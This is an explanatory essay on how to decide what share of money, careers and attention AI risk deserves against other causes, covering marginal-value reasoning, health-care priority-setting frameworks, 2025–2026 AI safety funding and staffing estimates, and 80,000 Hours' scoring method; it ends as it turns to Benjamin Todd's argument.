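# How to decide how much attention and money AI risk deserves against other global priorities

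## What has to be decided, and what makes a method transparent

Cause prioritisation is the practice of ranking broad problems, or causes, by how much good further effort on each would do. Causes include malaria, factory farming, pandemics, climate change and AI risk, which is the chance that advanced AI brings about a catastrophe through misuse, loss of human control or large social disruption. Donors, governments and people choosing a career have to decide how much money and time to spend on AI risk, which leaves less for other work such as providing bed nets against malaria.

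The comparison is difficult because the evidence differs in kind. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare deaths in villages with and without them, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research grant prevented. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much saving a child's life matters compared with making the century slightly safer or getting hens out of cages. Some members of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, have asked on its forum for an agreed and transparent method of deciding AI's share of attention and money. The first step in any such method is to specify which decision it is for.

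### Three decisions that look like one

"How much does AI risk deserve?" can mean: how much should society spend on it in total? It can mean: what share of one community's effort should it get? Or it can mean: where should the next dollar, or the next worker, go? The answers can differ even when everybody agrees on the facts. Here is an invented case in two lines:

Suppose the best way to divide $1 billion is $100 million for AI risk and $900 million for malaria. Outsiders already give $40 million to AI risk and $880 million to malaria, and a community holds the remaining $80 million. The community should then give $60 million to AI risk and $20 million to malaria. If it has so far given $60 million to AI risk and $19 million to malaria, its last $1 million should go to malaria.

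In this example, AI risk deserves 10 per cent of society's money, 75 per cent of the community's, and none of the next million. A critic who calls the 75 per cent absurd because AI risk is a tenth of the world's problem is confusing the community's share with society's. A member who argues that the next gift must go to AI risk because the world neglects it is confusing society's share with the best use of the next million.

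The example assumes that outsiders don't change their own spending in response. If a government cuts its AI safety budget because philanthropists are funding the work, part of the $60 million just replaces public money. The example also assumes that somebody knows the ideal split, which nobody does.

### Expected value and the last dollar

Many attempts to estimate that split start from expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. A risk-neutral donor, who considers only this average, prefers it to a project that is certain to save 90 lives, but many thoughtful people would choose the certain 90.

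A single grant changes the probability of an AI catastrophe very little, but the stakes are enormous, so a tiny error in estimating that change can greatly alter the grant's expected value. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in a million. Its expected value is 8,000 lives saved. If the true reduction is one in a billion, the expected value is 8 lives, and no experiment could distinguish between the two cases.

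A decision should also rest on marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money or work. A health programme that has spent $100 million and saved 50,000 lives has spent an average of $2,000 per life. If it went to the worst-hit districts first, the next million may save only 200 people, at $5,000 each, and this is the figure that matters to a donor today. Economists call this fall in marginal value diminishing returns.

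When returns diminish, a budget is best divided so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere. To see why, suppose the last dollar spent on malaria does 3 units of good and the last dollar spent on AI risk does 2. Moving a dollar from AI risk to malaria gains about 1 unit. Each further move lowers the good done by the last dollar spent on malaria and raises the good done by the last dollar spent on AI risk, until the two are equal and moving money no longer helps.

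The two-line example satisfies this rule if the good done in each cause grows with the logarithm of total spending, so that every doubling adds the same amount, and malaria gets nine times the weight of AI risk. With *x* million going to AI risk and *y* million to malaria, the last dollar does good in proportion to 1/*x* in AI risk and 9/*y* in malaria. Before the community gives anything, these values are 1/40 and 9/880, so a dollar does about 2.4 times as much good in AI risk, even though malaria has the larger weight. At $100 million and $900 million, both values are 1/100, and moving money between the causes would gain nothing.

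The rule has limits. A gift of $1,000 is too small to visibly change 1/40 or 9/880, so under the rule a small donor should give it all to one cause, and splitting it needs some other justification, such as doubt about one's own values. The rule can also fail when there are start-up costs. If a laboratory achieves nothing until it has staff and machines, returns rise before they fall, and a funder who equalises the good done by the last dollar can end up with two half-built laboratories. The deepest difficulty is that "equal good" presupposes a common unit. Somebody has to supply a moral weight, a number that converts one kind of benefit into another, before anyone can say that the last dollars do equal good. The scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability, discussed later, are a rough way of estimating the same marginal value.

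### Money, careers and attention

Money, careers and public attention need to be considered separately. Donors can split their money among causes in any proportion and redirect it within a week. A career is hard to divide, and changing its direction can waste training. A malaria biologist who retrains in machine learning gives up years of skill, and someone with different training may do more good by staying in their field, even if they rank causes the same way. No one person controls public attention, and more of it can do harm, for instance by making a technical question partisan.

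A field can also have plenty of one resource and too little of another. Where there are more grants than competent applicants, adding money helps much less than adding good researchers. So a claim that AI risk should get "30 per cent of our effort" is unclear until the speaker says whether that means money, people or press coverage. The rule about the last dollar still applies, but separately to each resource.

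### Ranking causes and ranking projects

A person can rank whole causes, such as AI risk and malaria, or projects within one cause, such as bed nets and malaria vaccines. Cross-cause prioritisation ranks individual projects regardless of cause, so it compares a grant to an AI safety laboratory directly with a net distribution in one country.

Comparisons within a cause are much easier than comparisons across causes, because most of the hard questions affect both options equally. Someone comparing two campaigns for caged hens can ignore the moral weight of a hen, because it multiplies both sides. But a comparison between one of those campaigns and bed nets depends almost entirely on that weight. If plausible values run from 0.01 to 0.9 of a human's, the campaign's estimated value relative to bed nets varies ninety-fold. Rankings within causes also don't combine into a ranking across them.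 We could know that hens come before wild fish, and AI risk before pandemics, and still not know how hens compare with pandemics.

Ranking causes is quick and can draw attention to a whole neglected field. But funders have to give money to organisations, and the top-ranked cause may have none ready to use it. If projects differ more within causes than causes differ from one another, a funder who picks the cause first also misses the best projects in all the others. Comparing projects across causes avoids that mistake, but it requires detailed evidence about each project as well as the contested moral weights.

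### A yardstick from health care

Health services have rationed care for decades among people who disagree about values, and they have developed a well-tested account of what makes a decision defensible. *Justice and procedure* (Rid, 2009) describes a typical case. A health provider considers paying for a costly new chemotherapy that would extend life by two months for about 60 per cent of patients with advanced cancer and no other option. The same money could pay for more effective treatments elsewhere. People who understand the evidence still disagree about whether to save the money for those treatments or give desperate patients a last chance.

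In *Resource Allocation and Priority Setting*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (2016) sorts such disputes into three unsolved problems: how much priority to give the worst off, when modest benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few, and when to offer people a fair chance instead of putting resources where the outcome is best. A planner who funds whatever buys the most healthy years per dollar has taken a side on all three. That planner gives the worst off no extra priority, lets modest benefits outweigh large ones whenever enough people receive them, and always chooses the best outcome over fair chances. Daniels therefore treats cost-effectiveness figures as an input to discussion, not as an algorithm. Donors who weigh bed nets for very poor children against a small cut in a risk to everyone alive face the same three problems.

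Some countries first tried to settle the matter by writing down principles. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, recounts how national commissions drew up lists of principles, which a critic found too general and too unclear in practice. Meanwhile, patients and clinicians often suspected that only cost counted. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* notes that Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin had proposed another approach in a 1997 article, based on the idea that people who cannot agree on principles may still agree on a fair process. They called this approach accountability for reasonableness, and Daniels and Sabin (2008) restate its four conditions in *Accountability for reasonableness*.

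- Publicity: decision makers disclose their decisions and the grounds for them.
- Relevance: the grounds are ones that fair-minded people, those looking for terms they can justify to one another, accept as bearing on the shared goal of meeting health needs. They need not agree with the decision itself.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and decision makers can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
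- Enforcement: somebody makes sure, by voluntary or public regulation, that the other conditions hold.

According to Daniels and Sabin, health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden were explicitly applying the framework by 2008. Researchers also use it to evaluate existing processes. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, a review of these evaluations, found that 12 of 16 studies used it. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative* applied it to Ontario's strategy on waiting times. The expert panels there relied on scientific evidence and mostly used similar reasoning. The study still judged the framework's relevance condition "only partially satisfied", because nobody had spelled out the reasons or applied them consistently and the public had no part in the decisions.

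The main objection is that a fair process can still give a bad answer. Rid separates three ways in which a procedure can relate to a just result. Any outcome of an unrigged roulette wheel is fair, because nothing apart from the spin defines fairness. When the person who cuts the cake gets the smallest piece, the right answer is equal slices, and the procedure secures it. A criminal trial also has a right answer, but courts sometimes convict the innocent. Rid concludes that accountability for reasonableness matches none of the three. Its relevance condition excludes some decisions, such as unjustified discrimination by race, but allows several others that may contradict one another. In the chemotherapy case, it allows both paying and refusing to pay. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, argue that a fair procedure can make a decision more legitimate without showing that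 it is justified, because some allocations of health care are better than others, whereas in a coin toss heads is morally no better than tails. They also propose checking whether an institution's stated policy and its actual decisions fit together, and treating a lasting mismatch as a warning sign.

Decisions about AI risk combine two of Rid's situations. The probability of a catastrophe and the effect of a given grant on it are matters of fact, like the guilt of the accused, and even an entirely open process can get them wrong. How to weigh hens against children looks more like the cases in which several answers remain defensible.

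Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, worries that decision makers who accept a long list of relevant criteria must balance them by intuition, which lets custom or vested interests influence the result unseen. His example is from 2005, when newspapers, patient groups and the health secretary pressed local English health authorities to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for early-stage disease before regulators had assessed its safety for that use. One authority that had held out reversed its decision after the secretary met its staff. Badano grants that publicity helps, since no official would openly give lobbying as the reason. But an official can still call the convenient weighting intuitive. Similarly, if a foundation publishes ten considerations and then a percentage for AI risk, readers can't tell how the considerations led to the number.

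We can apply the framework to methods for comparing causes by asking five questions. The question about rerunning the method goes beyond Daniels and Sabin's requirements and is included because of Badano's objection.

| Question | Where it comes from | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria stated? | Publicity and relevance | A funder announces a share for AI risk and gives no reasons |
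| Are the inputs public? | Publicity | The probabilities and moral weights stay in a private spreadsheet |
| Can an outsider rerun the method? | Badano's objection to intuitive balancing | Two people with the same inputs arrive at different shares |
| What would change the result? | Revision and appeal | No finding, however surprising, would move the share |
| Who decides? | Relevance and enforcement | Nobody outside the organisation can make a complaint count |

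The fit is weakest on the question of who decides. A public health service answers to courts and voters, but a private foundation answers to few people besides its board, and those it passes over, including hens and people not yet born, have no means of appeal. Relevance is also harder to satisfy because it relies on a shared goal, which donors lack if they disagree about whether animals or future generations count. Daniels remarked that the committees he was discussing, which decided on new medical technologies, had not faced the harder task of comparing quite different benefits across different groups of patients under a budget limit. Anyone who compares AI risk with malaria faces that task from the start.

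## How much effort AI risk receives now

Someone who concludes that AI risk deserves $1 billion a year needs to know how much it already gets to tell whether to add money or withdraw it. Published totals for the same year differ several-fold, mainly because the people counting disagree about what counts as AI risk work.

### Money from donors

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund, a platform where people propose projects in public and donors fund them, is one of the thirteen. As of 1 November 2026, the amounts add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though many of them are Manifund's best guesses.

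| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Commitments, some covering several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring material that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit that also covers animal welfare |
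| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | A target for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from one grant round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mostly estimates and plans |

Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, though Manifund doubts that this changes the total much. Some entries also include money for other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row covers a whole grant round, and 86 per cent of the 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

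Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of its money. Sources differ on how much it gave in 2025. Its public grants list shows $324 million from its AI fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Manifund calculates $409 million by also counting grants from a second fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks in general.

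Coefficient's own figures are for money committed, some of which will be spent in later years. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, covers three years, or about $23 million a year. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. If its commitments fall next year, the organisations it funds could still be growing.

### Pledged, approved and paid

The gap between money promised and money paid is widest at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its grants for 2025 at about $41 million, or 0.025 per cent of the value of those holdings. Nearly all of that was a $40.5 million award to more than 200 nonprofits (Associated Press, 2025). Manifund counts none of it as AI safety funding.

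The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but the pledge covers medical research as well as what it calls AI resilience, and the Associated Press found no timetable. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, promised at least $1 billion within a year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, but that sum also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By November, the foundation had not published a list of them.

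Manifund relays a September report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. By December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. None of these figures shows how much was for AI risk. Another $50 million went to 163 local nonprofits, including arts and journalism groups, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

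Companies often pledge their own products. Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes subsidised security tools, training and support from OpenAI for water utilities, electric grid operators and similar bodies. That help may be valuable, but it probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, and a laboratory can't use it to pay salaries. In October the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

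Some pledges to AI safety have produced little. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, but dissolved the team within a year. The Navigation Fund, a foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money does not seem to have arrived and the pledge no longer appears on its website.

Much larger sums may follow. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. He then asks how much would remain for AI safety after allowing for how easily owners can sell their assets, how fast they give, and which causes they choose. Manifund's table has no row for gifts from AI company employees. Some of these gifts may reach the field through other funders, though Astralis refuses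 money from major AI companies and their staff.

### Staff in companies, institutes and universities

Rough headcounts from organisations' websites in 2025 give about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers on AI safety, with 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. The counts err in both directions. They include 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there estimated 18. They also include 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a colleague thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from very advanced AI.

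These headcounts put the combined safety staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at about 105, much lower than another estimate. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column by Parmy Olson in Mint, reports 373 at those three companies and xAI, or roughly 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. After the companies declined to provide figures, Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai included people on temporary safety fellowships and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward, and it counted protecting users' mental health as safety work.

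OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic, credited with 119 people, objected that safety work runs through all its main teams. That may well be true, but none of the companies gave its own numbers, so outsiders can't check it.

Government institutes are small. By the same rough headcounts, the UK AI Security Institute has about 75 people working on AI safety, the European AI Office 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10. Their funding is hard to separate from other funders' money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million, includes contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several of the philanthropic funders that Manifund tracks. The individual amounts are unpublished, so adding the full £27 million to the donors' total would count some money twice.

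University research is the hardest to count. A computer scientist may spend half the week testing language models on standard benchmarks and half looking for ways to stop them from deceiving users, without ever calling any of it AI safety.

### How the definition changes the total

Figures for AI safety funding in 2024 vary widely. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts global spending at just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

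The choice of starting figure affects how large an increase the argument supports. Impatient_Longtermist divided an economist's recommended American budget by the $100 million figure and concluded that the United States should spend at least 3,000 times as much. Starting from $750 million reduces the multiple to about 400, which is still very large.

We can build up the 2026 total one definition at a time. We assume that each of Glass.ai's 373 company staff costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

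| What counts as AI risk spending in 2026 | Running total |
|---|---|
| Grants listed publicly by 1 November by Coefficient's AI fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, BlueDot Impact and Manifund | $0.32 billion |
| Everything that Manifund's funders expect to give, except the OpenAI Foundation | $1.6 billion |
| Add Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation | $1.85 billion |
| Add company safety staff | $2.2 billion |
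| Add OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge at its stated value, all in one year | $3.2 billion |

The last total is ten times the first, and it still leaves out government institutes' own budgets, university salaries, and most reliability work, such as stopping a customer-service model from inventing refund policies. Some of that reliability work may help keep more capable systems under control, and some may only improve a product.

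The best definition of AI risk work depends on the decision it informs. A donor choosing where to send the next dollar should count any work that makes that dollar less useful. If company engineers are already solving a problem, a grant for the same problem adds little, even if the engineers call their work quality control. The donor should also leave out a foundation's gifts to local arts groups, even if the foundation has "AI" in its name. Someone checking whether a foundation has kept its promises should instead count the money it has paid out.

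### Beside other causes

Comparing the effort that different causes receive requires defining effort the same way for each. In 2023 the United Kingdom had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs, roughly 600 times the worldwide headcount for AI safety. But the British figure counts jobs across green industries, while the AI safety figure leaves out most people who make AI products more reliable.

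If philanthropic giving to climate has stayed at its 2023 level, it is now five to eight times what Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026, down from the twenty times that Coefficient estimated. The climate and AI safety figures both exclude government and business spending.

The clearest comparison with pandemic funding comes from Coefficient, which funds both areas. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. In both 2024 and 2025 it committed between five and six times as much to AI. However, the two categories overlap. The OpenAI Foundation classifies protective equipment and indoor air cleaning as AI resilience, on the grounds that AI could help someone design a pathogen, while another foundation can count the same work as pandemic preparedness.

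The available figures for global health cover only one donor's gifts, a tiny part of the field's funding, which also includes aid budgets and national health services. Coefficient has set aside $175 million in 2026 for projects recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which said needs were greater than a year earlier because of aid cuts. When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy grants might affect. The malaria charity reports that Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Anyone adding up spending on both causes will have to decide which one to count these investments under.

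Figures for farm animals and nuclear weapons are even less complete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $2 million to $4 million for an animal welfare round in 2026, compared with $63 million recommended in its main round. Coefficient reports that its farm animal giving is growing significantly but doesn't give a sum. Longview runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy but doesn't publish how much it gives. This limited information shows what particular donors prefer but can't establish which cause the world neglects most.

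### Whether a famous risk can still be neglected

Attention to AI, spending on AI and spending on reducing its risks are different quantities. Some people conflate them when they argue that AI risk is no longer neglected because everybody is talking about AI.

Attention to AI has grown. The number of researchers who list AI governance as a field on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. But public attention covers everything from homework to share prices, and concern about chatbots in schools does not add to research on loss of control.

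Spending on AI is far larger than spending on its risks. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Cash burn is the amount by which spending exceeds income, so the company's full costs are higher. That burn alone is about 24 times what all of Manifund's funders expect to give. Some of the money may reduce risk, since customers avoid models that misbehave, and some may increase it by bringing more capable systems sooner.

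The sceptics have a stronger case about risk reduction itself. Manifund's total more than triples between 2025 and 2026, and Coefficient's commitments are on course to grow about sixfold in two years. Methods that score causes by neglectedness use present spending as an input, so a score based on 2024 figures is badly out of date. If the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, as in the earlier two-cause example, tripling the total cuts the value of the next dollar to a third, other things being equal. They may not be equal, since Coefficient is spending faster partly because it thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years.

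The new money is also unevenly spread. Coefficient argued in 2025 that it could find giving opportunities for outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars from its main funder, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures. It gave the example of conservative policy groups, which benefit from visibly conservative donors and may not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient made this estimate while appealing for more donors, and before this year's growth, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the exact multiple.

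People who can direct the money well are also scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to give tens of billions of dollars through a tiny number of advisers. Manifund's thirteen funders together have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give this year. Small projects can still go unfunded. In 2026, the new programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a share of $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33.

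## Scoring problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, ranks world problems by how much good one more person could do by working on each. It looks for problems that are large, that few people already work on, and that extra work would help to solve. AI risk has topped its list since 2016, and in 2025 it made AI its main focus.

Coefficient Giving created the framework, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours then developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, and published its version in April 2016. At first, 80,000 Hours judged solvability by impression. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a forum post from early 2017, redefined solvability as the share of a problem we would expect to solve by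 doubling the resources devoted to it. With this definition, multiplying the three factors gives an estimate of the good done by each extra dollar or worker.

### How the three factors multiply

That number is the good done by an extra dollar, or an extra year of work. The framework splits it into three fractions:

> good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise in resources / extra dollar)

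Scale is the good done divided by the share of the problem solved, solvability is the share of the problem solved divided by the proportional rise in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional rise in resources divided by the extra dollars spent. When the three are multiplied, the share solved and the rise in resources cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness equals one divided by current funding, since an extra $1 million is a 10 per cent rise for a problem that gets $10 million and a 1 per cent rise for one that gets $100 million.

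The equation is true by definition, so people can only dispute the numbers that go into it. The table below compares two invented problems, and its third column shows Problem A with ten times the money.

| | Problem A | Problem B | A with ten times the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
| Current funding | $100 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
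| Share solved by doubling the funding | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Good done by the next $1 million | 0.72 units | 1.44 units | 0.072 units |

The bottom row again assumes logarithmic returns, so every doubling of funding solves the same share of the problem. The good done by the next $1 million is then scale times the share solved per doubling, divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) times current funding in millions. For A, that is 1,000 × 0.05 / (0.693 × 100), or 0.72. These figures are rates at the current level of funding. Returns fall slightly as money is spent, so a full $1 million spent on B would yield 1.38 units.

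So the next dollar does twice as much good in B, although solving A would be worth ten times as much as solving B. If A's funding rises tenfold, B's advantage grows from twofold to twentyfold, even though A's importance hasn't changed.

The same numbers also give an ideal split, since the rule about the last dollar implies that each problem's funding should be proportional to its scale times its solvability. That product is 50 for A and 10 for B, so A should get five times as much as B. If A starts with $100 million and B with $10 million, the next $10 million should all go to B, and after that A should get five dollars for every one that goes to B. Neglectedness affects where the next dollar should go, but not the ideal split.

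### From fractions to points

Problems differ so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours put each factor on a logarithmic scale, like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Two extra points represent a tenfold increase in a factor, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. A problem scores 4 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1 per cent of it, and 6 if doubling the effort would solve 10 per cent. Removing a 10 per cent risk of human extinction scores 16 for scale.

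An early profile of AI risk put the chance of a severe, perhaps existential catastrophe within a century at around 10 per cent and funding at about $100 million a year, and estimated that doubling that funding would remove about 1 per cent of the most serious risks. On the published scales, these estimates score 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. The total of 26 means that one extra worker lowers existential risk by about one in a million. The estimates give the same result without the points, because a doubling removes 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, or 0.1 percentage points, and one worker is about a thousandth of a doubling. The organisation warned readers not to put weight on such absolute figures, and used the totals only to compare problems.

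The weakest input is the estimate of the risk. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 2022 profile, kept the estimate of 10 per cent but noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5 per cent and others much higher than 50. The range from 0.5 to 50 per cent is hundredfold, which is worth four points. 80,000 Hours said it was reasonably confident that one problem beat another when the gap was four points or more, and treated three or less as closer to a tie. Disagreement about the risk alone can therefore cancel a four-point lead. Problem B's twentyfold advantage in the third column is worth only 2.6 points, so it would count as a close call.

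The scale score depends on moral weights. In the scale table, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point counts as equal to adding a billion years of healthy life each year, or to raising the incomes of the poorest two billion people by $3 trillion a year. 80,000 Hours says that these conversions are its own judgement calls, which it doesn't fully explain, and that they are not fully up to date. A reader who thinks averting extinction is worth a tenth of what the table assumes can subtract two points from AI risk's scale score and recalculate the total.

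Publishing the scales also lets outsiders catch mistakes. The article scores an example problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time workers at 4 for neglectedness, because the money dominates. But its table gives $10 billion a score of 2, so the mistake makes the problem look ten times as neglected as it should.

### The scores AI risk received, and why they disappeared

The numbers went through several versions. In an early list, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, causes got marks from 1 to 5 relative to one another:

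| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

By 2016 AI risk had its own score, the highest of ten. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that it was rated more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which came last, a gap of more than six points. Readers could take a quiz to see how the order changed under other assumptions. 80,000 Hours didn't take the largest gaps literally. It said that a very high score might be an unnoticed mistake, and that work on unfashionable problems sometimes proves useful in unexpected ways.

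Anders Sandberg used the same three factors in *Best problems to work on?* and got a different order. He plotted the published scores in three dimensions, then gave his own ranking of threats to humanity's survival, with nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. He put nuclear war first because it seemed to him much more likely than the other current risks. He added that AI might still come first for a specialised research group that could do something about its neglect.

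80,000 Hours later dropped the numerical scores. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained why in a forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Koehler wrote that the organisation's views weren't based on the rough estimates behind the scores, and that the scores made those views look more precise than they were. Instead, Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, took the previous list as a starting point, discussed it with colleagues, and made the final decision. Koehler used no formula to combine the answers, and the organisation didn't publish the surveys.

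The forum user who had raised the question pointed out that the ranking matters. In a 2022 survey, 58 per cent of about 3,480 people in effective altruism said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. He suggested scoring the factors that actually drove the ranking, or combining the advisers' views by a fixed rule. Koehler wasn't sure this was worth the time of a two-person research staff, and expected any new numbers to be misleading in the same way.

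Removing numbers that weren't being used was honest, but readers can no longer see which factor put a problem ahead, change it, and recompute the total. A less drastic way to avoid false precision is to publish a range for each factor.

### The turn to AI in 2025

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping people deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. AI risk was already its top-ranked problem, so the decision changed how it used its staff without changing the ranking. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons. First, AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most 80,000 Hours staff would have predicted five years before. Second, people can still influence the outcome before laws and norms are set. Third, 80,000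 Hours could help more people do so, but didn't have enough research staff to cover AI well alongside everything else.

The first two reasons are about time, which the formula leaves out. It uses a problem's size, funding and solvability at one moment, so a problem that we can work on only in the next five years gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that we can put off for fifty. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* named urgency alongside scale and neglect as a reason to put AI first. That is sensible, but the argument now depends on more than the three factors, and nobody has published a score for urgency.

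80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might fail, and accepted that other causes would now get less attention. It said it might reconsider if it learned something new about the path of AI or its own ability to help, and that it planned to work out which signs to look for. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* accepted that the move might be justified but expressed unease about the lack of transparency and of input from others. Another forum user, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to commit publicly to a test, such as returning to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models failed a named benchmark by 2030. Outsiders would then have known what evidence could reverse the decision. A critic also charged that 80,000 Hours was treating the analysis of causes as finished. Koehler answered that people and organisations have always had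 to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good.

80,000 Hours then updated its public list in June. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* put AI-enabled power grabs near the top and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. It also removed building effective altruism and global priorities research, the two highest-scoring causes in the early table. The organisation still thinks both matter, but had always found it hard to rank them against the problems they are meant to help solve.

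As of March 2026 the list is in order but has no numbers. AI systems that gain power against human interests come first, then power grabs with AI, then catastrophic pandemics. A group of newer problems follows, among them the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human control through economic competition. War between great powers, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change come after those. Alongside the list, 80,000 Hours sets out which assumptions matter most to the order:

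- If AGI is not coming soon or won't transform the world, and if neither future generations nor very uncertain projects deserve special weight, factory farming and global health move up.
- If animals don't count either, global health might come first.
- If only people alive today count, but AGI really does arrive by 2030 and transforms the world, AI and pandemics could plausibly still come first.

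This is the most useful part of the page for anyone who disagrees, since it lets them find the assumption they reject and see roughly what follows. But it shows only which way the ranking would move, not how far. A reader who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 can't tell whether that is enough to keep AI on top. 80,000 Hours also says it no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, so its views on them will probably go out of date. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to help farmed fish, for example, the list may be slow to reflect it.

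### Todd's path from health to AI

Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, gives the fullest recent defence of the ranking in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026). He argues in steps, each meant to find something larger or more neglected than the last.

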